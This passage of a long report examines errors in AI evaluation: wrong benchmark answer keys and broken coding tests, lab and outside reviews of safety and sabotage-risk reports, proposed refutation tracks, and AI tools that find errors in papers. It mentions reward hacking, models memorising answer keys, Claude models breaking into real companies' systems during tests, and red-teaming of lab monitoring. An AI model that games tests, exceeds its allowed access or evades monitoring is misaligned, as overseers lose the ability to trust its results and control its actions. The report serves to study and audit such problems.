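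| AI 2027 use of RE-Bench | Reporting | titotal, by reading the code | 0; Lifland's answers appeared in the critique | Promised clarification on the website | Yes, but with less support from data |
| Charge of "falsehood" in the critique | Reporting | Unclear | Unclear | Marked edit with an apology | Partly; the charge was withdrawn but the complaint stands |
| AI Futures Model charts | Not specified | Unclear | Unclear | Dated notes beside the charts | Yes, with slightly later dates |
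| Chinchilla's third method | Statistical and reporting | Besiroglu and colleagues, by refitting data from the plots | Unclear | Replication paper by another team | Yes, and with better support |
| FiveThirtyNine | Alleged leak in the test data (disputed) | LessWrong readers and FutureSearch | Unclear | None agreed | Disputed |

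## How often are the benchmark questions themselves wrong?

Audits of popular benchmarks have found faults in about one in eleven to nearly one in three questions, though the audits count different kinds of fault. A faulty benchmark produces wrong scores even when a lab's own work is sound, and the error spreads further than one in a single paper because every lab that uses the benchmark repeats it.

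### How a wrong answer key changes a score

Suppose 6% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A perfect model would then score 94%. For any model that never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key:

measured score = true accuracy × (1 − share of wrong answers in the key)

Errors in the answer key lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. A model that answers half the questions correctly would score 47%, three points too low. If it answered 98% correctly, it would score about 92%, and about three-quarters of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the key.

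Small differences between scores near the maximum can therefore be meaningless or even put the worse model ahead. If a benchmark of 500 questions has 30 wrong answers in its key, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A model that gives the key's wrong answer on ten of those 30 questions, perhaps because it memorised the key during training, and answers the rest correctly scores 96%. Even with a perfect key, chance could shift a score of 94% on 500 questions by about two points in either direction.

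### Finding bad questions from models' answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used models' past answers to decide which questions to check first. The method assumes that a benchmark measures one underlying ability, in which case a model that does well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get any given question right. When weaker models get a question right and stronger ones get it wrong, the question may be flawed.

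The team collected answers from between 40 and 91 models on each of nine benchmarks and measured how strongly success on each question correlated with success on the others. Reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). That figure covers only the questions ranked most suspicious, so the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark could be far lower.

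Some of the faults were in MMLU, a widely used exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Its compilers had cut some questions from five options to four and removed the correct one. The answer marked correct for one clinical question was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, but it in fact rises. Gema and colleagues had already re-annotated MMLU in 2024, found an especially high error rate in virology, and released a corrected version called MMLU-Redux.

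The number of faulty questions also depends on what is considered a fault. In GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, an earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as ambiguous or having the wrong answer in the key. Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30 of the first 100 questions, but about 28 of these were due to a leaderboard's grading software, which might accept "$7" and reject "$7.00". Fixing such an easy test can change the ranking of the top models because their scores are close together. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the earlier review.

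One of the nine benchmarks, AIR-Bench, measures safety, and one of its original authors reviewed the flagged questions. One prompt asked for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman, who runs a technology company. It was meant to test whether models would produce a negative stereotype of a woman, but models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores.

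### Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which now has 2,500 expert-level questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors while testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. That July, it reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in those subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the audit as a mix of human review and AI analysis. The research could itself be mistaken, so a conflict doesn't prove that HLE's answer is wrong. FutureHouse also had a stake in the result, since wrong answers in the benchmark would lower its agents' scores.

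The way the organisers collected questions probably made wrong answer keys more common. They offered $500,000 in prizes and rejected questions that leading models could answer. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and the models matched none of them, 3,500 would have passed, or 27% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors, but The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

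The organisers responded in a revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), where they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers overall and about 18% in a biology, chemistry and health subset. Counting every question on which a single expert dissented would have raised the 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, so much of the gap between the two audits seems to come from the counting rule. Yet the organisers still described every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable" in the abstract of the *Nature* version, published six months after FutureHouse's audit.

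In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited all 2,500 questions. They had outside experts examine each one and compared its answer with several models' attempts. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Not all the revisions (46% of questions) affect scores, because some changed only the written explanation, which graders don't use.

The team then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and tabulated the scores of seven:

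| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Questions with an edited problem or answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2%, 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9%, 47.5% |
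| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3%, 43.1% |

These scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that affected grading. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the edited questions. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the test (7.8 ÷ 29.9). The same calculation gives almost exactly the same figure for four of the other models.

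The ranking barely changed, so the original HLE was better at comparing these models than at measuring how much they knew. The gains may be somewhat too large, because models helped propose and check the repairs, which could have pulled the new answers towards the ones models tend to give. Some edits are also debatable. For example, one question asked how often a language model accepts text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences between chip routines, and the revised answer is "always". The original is defensible for real hardware, so this looks more like a dispute about what the question meant than an error.

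Zhai and colleagues made reporting errors of their own. For six of the seven models, the overall gain stated in their text differs from the one in their table by up to 0.7 points.

### Coding tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real software bugs. A model receives a description of the bug and the existing code, and its fix must pass hidden tests.

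In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of those tasks, which its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

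The 59.4% applies only to a subset of tasks chosen for their difficulty. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share of flawed tasks could be higher because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

But models can solve almost impossible tasks if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had put in that category, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Faulty tests were therefore lowering scores while memorisation was raising them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

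OpenAI retracted that recommendation after a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, which it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

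The best model had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes, so a broken benchmark can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

### Answers that are easy to guess

A multiple-choice question can be a poor test even if its answer key is correct. TruthfulQA (2021) measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. One multiple-choice version paired each correct answer with several incorrect ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. Only one option could be right, so a model could rule out any two that meant the same thing. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that simple rules like this could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.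 A working version of these rules got about two-thirds right, compared with 22% for random guessing.

The benchmark's creators saw a draft of the critique and published a fix the day before the critique appeared. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) gave each question one correct and one incorrect answer, matched in length and format where possible. They thought past scores were probably still valid, because models ranked similarly on both versions and nearly all scored higher on the new one. The higher scores are weak evidence, since a random guess between two options is right half the time.

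The correct answers in the new version can also be guessed from their wording. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a simple statistical classifier that uses only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and how many negations it contains. Without seeing the questions, it identified correct answers 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, the main reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a language model trained on the answers alone reached 83%.

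A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out from the options that the question is about recycling and answer it properly.

### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Guessable questions have a different effect on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed that knowledge from a model, so a lower score is better.

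*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the biology options without the questions. All three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%). Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20.

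A model with no dangerous knowledge could therefore score well above 25%. If it got all 405 of those questions right and guessed the rest, it would score about 49%:

31.8% + (68.2% × 25%) ≈ 49%

This is probably too high for weaker models, which wouldn't spot every shortcut. Still, a safeguard that removed all the relevant knowledge could appear to have partly failed. These faults are in the answer options rather than the answer key, and no published audit appears to have checked whether WMDP's answer key is correct.

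### What happens to published scores

Benchmark creators usually release a repair as a new version, as Evans and colleagues did with TruthfulQA and METR did with its task suite. The HLE organisers ran a public bug bounty and planned a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Outsiders can't change the original, so they publish a list of questions to keep. FutureHouse released a vetted set of HLE questions, and *Deep Ignorance* introduced an 868-question version of the WMDP biology test. Namjoo and colleagues cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs of answers to 476. On the smaller set, their classifier scored close to chance, and the ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same.

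These repairs don't change the scores that labs have already published. If only the answer key was wrong, a lab can regrade saved answers, but if the question changed, it has to run the model again, and older models may no longer be available. Readers can also mistake a change of benchmark version for progress. GPT-5.2 scores 33% on the original HLE and 43% on HLE-Verified. That difference is far larger than Anthropic's correction to Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score, which was a tenth of a point.

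Faulty questions can also be copied into other benchmarks. In HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the false answers to one set of questions average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so length alone is often enough to identify the false ones. A later benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from that set with the original labels, so repairing HaluEval wouldn't fix the copies.

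## Who checks safety results, before and after publication?

Outsiders found many of these faulty questions because they could read the benchmarks and their answer keys. Much of the evidence behind a system card is private, so the lab's own staff can check it first, followed by outsiders to whom the lab gives access.

### Checks inside the organisation

For the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and summarised the results in a report. The Alignment Stress Testing team then independently critiqued that report. Both teams' documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided how strict each model's safeguards had to be.

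The review was meant to support Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it couldn't rule that out. The decision left a wide margin for error, so a reviewer could reasonably agree with it without checking every number behind it.

Anthropic later disclosed two errors in the card. The card gave wrong reward-hacking rates, but these were in a separate chapter, so the second team may never have reviewed them. It also gave some wrong scores for the DNA-screening test. That test was one of the dangerous-capability tests, so either the reviewers missed the mistake or someone made it later, while preparing the card.

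Anthropic has published at least one internal review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report, and Anthropic released their review with it. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers thought of the argument, not only that a review took place.

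The company also has its models review its work. The Fable 5 card includes the model's own review of the alignment assessment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar section. A model can catch slips, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when a reader asked it to look for problems in the Mythos Preview plots. But a model's approval of its own assessment is weak evidence that it is safe, because a model that was hiding something could also approve.

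METR checks individual test runs before it publishes a time horizon. Each AI model attempts each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. Staff look for reward hacking by hand, with keyword searches and with language models. Several people then examine the flagged runs and decide how to score them. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need fixing.

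The scores go into METR's analysis code only after this review, so the reviewers had little chance of noticing the penalty that distorted METR's horizons until March 2026. The published horizon would still have been wrong even if every run had been scored correctly.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR also checks other organisations' work. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and a review of the methods OpenAI used to test its gpt-oss models. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

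For the earliest of the five, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what would be hidden from readers. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic withheld from the public.

In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to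 its comments that did not alter any conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, so an equally careful reader of the public version might not have reached that view.

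Two other reviews, both by METR, dealt with the worry that AI systems could speed up technical progress dangerously by automating research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's February report, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers its August report. METR had much more access for the second review, which it published in November. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had begun giving METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October.

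| METR's review | What METR could see | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The February report and some non-public material | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion that risk was very low |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk was probably low, but the evidence couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated research | The private August report and extensive non-public data | Risk was low, but Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |

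Most of these conclusions are about how strong an argument is, so a count of errors can't include them. METR could be right that a report doesn't support its conclusion even if every number in the report is correct.

Anthropic revised its reports around the time of the reviews. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March 3 one. METR (2026) expected a similar update to the February risk report. In both cases METR published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. It is less clear how many of Anthropic's changes METR prompted.

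These reviews also came late. METR published its assessment of the Opus 4.6 report five weeks after Anthropic released the model, and those of the July models in October and November. Outside tests before a release are quicker and narrower. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tests to set one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgement partly on information from Anthropic.

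METR has also tried to defeat labs' safeguards. A staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, attacked OpenAI's monitoring and also found new weaknesses. Attacking a safeguard can disprove a claim about it, which is difficult to do by reviewing a document.

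### Who pays METR?

METR takes no cash from AI labs for its services, but it accepts free use of their models for research. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this doesn't make METR independent. Free model access is worth a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.

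Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators working inside labs to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

METR has said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion and that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. These criticisms make the objections about money and friendship less persuasive, although nobody knows whether METR would publish something so damaging that it would lose access. The objection about size is harder to answer. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

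### Looking for errors after publication

Once a result is public, anyone can check it, and critics often publish on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Their record is mixed. titotal's critique of AI 2027 led to a bug fix, and TruthfulQA was updated after its creators saw TurnTrout's draft. The claim that METR's 80% horizons were ten times too long was wrong as first stated. The LessWrong questions about the Mythos Preview plots and the forecasting bot's leaked answers remain unresolved. These are well-known cases, so they can't show what share of forum criticism is right.

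Some organisations, including the AI Futures Project and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, have offered bounties for finding errors. Psychology also has a bounty programme, called ERROR.

Organised reproduction efforts cover more papers, but confirming the problems they find takes longer than finding them. People haven't yet checked most of the verdicts from the ICML 2026 exercise, whereas the organisers of the much smaller STAI-X audit closed every issue they raised. Authors have reason to recheck their papers when there are many unconfirmed problems, but readers can't tell from those problems which results to stop using.

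Schaeffer and colleagues describe several older efforts in machine learning:

- The ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge ran again the next year and led to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which now has its own conference.
- ML Retrospectives, held at two conferences in 2020, invited authors to correct mistakes in their own earlier papers.
- The journal TMLR invites reproducibility studies and gives them a special certification.

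They don't report how many results these efforts checked or how many errors they confirmed. They complain that the efforts focus on whether a result can be reproduced, though a misleading result may reproduce perfectly.

### The proposal for a refutations track

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the large conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a "refutations and critiques" track, with its own reviewers and standards, for papers that challenge earlier research.

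They doubt that better peer review is practical, though it might seem a simpler answer. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes longer. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as less than a decade earlier, and the supply of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly.

They argue that critics currently have few good places to publish. One researcher found that a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, had beaten a badly tuned competitor. The researcher described the problem only on Twitter, believing that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. A critique in the journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. The paper that introduced a technique called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, and its second author has said publicly that the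 other author's results weren't reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments around the internet.

ICLR lets people comment publicly on submissions. Schaeffer used this to argue that a 2025 submission had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the decision and selected it for a spotlight. This account comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who grant that each of their anecdotes probably has another side.

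In the proposed track, researchers whose paper was criticised could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track might have to give up anonymous review, since a critic's evidence could include public exchanges with those researchers. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant, and reject minor complaints. The proposal is modelled on the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, when it decided that its ordinary reviewing criteria didn't suit that work.

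Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections to the track, including that conferences already accept important critiques and that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. They reply to the first that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized, or occasionally have ties to it. On the second, they hope the reviewing standards would keep such submissions out.

Refutations can be wrong, and this objection has the clearest evidence behind it. A 2025 paper reported that "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a method for protecting image classifiers from manipulated images, was not robust. The researchers who wrote that paper then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. titotal and the critic of METR's 80% horizons also had to withdraw or correct something. Reviewers and a reply from the researchers being criticized might have caught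 these mistakes sooner, so the mistakes are more a reason to review critiques carefully than a reason not to publish them.

The proposers wrote several of the critiques they cite, so they have an interest in the outcome. They also acknowledge relying on anecdotes because better evidence is scarce. They suggest starting with a pilot, which could also show whether a new track can find enough reviewers when the existing tracks can't.

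The track would do less for AI safety than for machine learning in general. Schaeffer and colleagues designed it for criticism of conference papers, so a critic of a system card or a lab's blog post might still have nowhere to publish. It would also exclude most of the small reporting errors that Bianchi and colleagues counted. Those need a correction from the authors, and a wrong table entry doesn't justify a full paper.

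### What outsiders cannot check

A new track or a bigger bounty would not help with errors that only people inside a lab can see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such case. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test).

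The July announcement counted one incident too few. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for the review was enough to expose the omission, which an outsider with only the July announcement could not have found.

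Anthropic then searched much more widely, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is reassuring, but it is a small test, since a scan that caught only half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching those four.

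Giving outsiders a random sample of transcripts wouldn't have solved the problem either. Suppose each of the four incidents was in a single transcript, and a reviewer read a million of the 481 million:

chance of seeing at least one incident = 1 − (1 − 1/481)⁴ ≈ 0.8%

A reviewer looking for rare events has to search the whole collection or know where to look. Either way, the reviewer needs the lab's help, and the July search shows that the lab may not know where to look either.

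Private test questions, such as most of METR's tasks, create a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Outsiders also can't rerun tests on models they can't use. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, covers unreleased models and refers to one only as "Model 2".

Even a reviewer with access may be unable to share the evidence behind its conclusions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR was allowed to say where redactions mattered. But METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader would be most useful for evidence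 of that kind.

Less redaction than this is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR said no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

One dispute concerns how Anthropic described the extent to which AI speeds up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, though still large. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative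 than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate by this calculation, since 1.97 is less than two. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public wording gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to two, and only someone with both versions could have pointed this out.

More access wouldn't make every claim checkable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" labs is premature, because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Schaeffer and colleagues recount a similar complaint by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini about InstaHide, a method for protecting training data. Carlini objected that its creators called it private without defining the term, so no attack could prove them wrong.

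Anthropic's risk ratings are easier to check for consistency than for accuracy. Anyone could see whether the "low" in the Fable 5 summary matched the "very low" in Section 2.4, but to judge whether "very low" was right, they would need to know what evidence would have shown it was wrong.

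## How well can AI systems find errors in research?

Language models can read far more papers than people have time to check. Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught 60% of the errors they planted. By mid-2026 the best systems were finding about 70% of planted errors. One reader also used Claude to spot the suspicious plot labels in the Mythos Preview card. It is much less clear how many false alarms these systems raise, and false alarms take up experts' time.

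### Planted errors

Most tests add mistakes to existing papers, so researchers know what a model should find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak began deleting important text as well as altering it. One deleted sentence had explained how a study calculated its main measure.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best result, finding 71 of the 100 errors in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 that month, fewer than the 59 that the older Opus 4.6 had found in March, though Litvak warns against reading much into small gaps. Running the same model three times found no more errors, but different models missed different errors, and together the general-purpose models found 91. Adding two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, raised the total only to 93. Refine.ink cost about $50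 a paper, compared with about 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the systems did.

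*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) reported almost the same top score on papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the planted errors when it worked through each paper passage by passage and kept a running summary, and 59.8% when it read the whole paper in one go.

With the passage-by-passage method, GPT-5.5 caught 85% of flaws in experiments, 83% of false claims and 70% of faulty reasoning, but 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did best on mathematics, so it isn't clear which errors models find hardest. Some of the planted changes may have been harmless. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of them by hand and judged only 33 to be definite errors. The doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and claims about results.

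Models did much worse in an August 2026 audit. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and made sure each paper still contained the evidence against its errors. Two models wrote ordinary reviews and found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to cross-check the numbers, figures and claims raised this to 22.2%.

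The models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, are much older and weaker than GPT-5.5, so the audit is poor evidence about the best systems available in 2026. In ordinary reviews, their detection rates varied widely by type of error:

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
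| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One example of a reversed trend is a sentence claiming that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show it rising. Neither model reliably checked claims against the figures they described, and both models found fewer errors overall when given the figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged which ones the reviews had found, which may have raised its own scores.

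The extra instruction may still help newer models. A model asked to review a paper may comment on its strengths and weaknesses without checking whether the paper's numbers agree with each other.

### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make by accident. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors that researchers had acknowledged in 83 of their own papers. Of these errors, 59 had led to errata and 32 to retractions. In May 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, 10.1%, and a precision of 3.1%.

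The precision figures are probably too low. Son and colleagues counted every flag outside their list of errors as a false alarm, but 76 of the 83 papers had only one listed error, and the audits of AI papers suggest that several mistakes per paper is normal. However, after experts examined some of the models' answers in mathematics and materials science, Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the models were finding real errors missing from the list.

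Newer models have done much better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. In results published in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass, while Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into segments and has a separate agent examine each segment, with more computing time for the difficult ones. It then merges the agents' reports and removes duplicates.

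The improvement since 2025 is real but hard to measure. Google's team used a more lenient grader than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. The team's results table also gives 21.1% as the earlier best score on equation and proof errors, but that was o3's score on all 91 errors, including duplicated images. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had found 62.6% at least once in four attempts. Google's tool may also have found some answers online, since it can search the web and the corrections and retractions were public. Jayaram and colleagues give no precision figure.

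### Trials with authors

AI systems that find errors may be most useful before publication, when authors can fix a mistake without an erratum and can often recognise a false alarm quickly. NeurIPS (2024) tried a limited version with an assistant that checked papers against the conference's checklist of good practice. It did not check whether their results were right.

Authors used the assistant on 234 submissions, and over 70% of those who answered a survey found it useful. Of the 52 who described problems with it, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict. It was also easy to fool. The organisers had GPT-4o rewrite the checklist answers without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new answers described hardware that the paper didn't mention or gave a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant accepted them.

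Google's tool, using the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, looked for actual errors in more than 4,700 papers before the submission deadlines of two conferences, STOC in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, which specialises in theory, 11.6% of 124 authors said the same. One of them, Vijay Vazirani, said it had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm, which he fixed in time.

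These shares may be too high for submissions as a whole, because authors who found the tool helpful had more reason to answer. Even among those who answered, only 64.8% at ICML and 55.8% at STOC rated the feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

Users of a public review website run by Nguyen and colleagues had similar complaints. They liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these votes can't establish the tool's precision.

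### Projects that scan the literature

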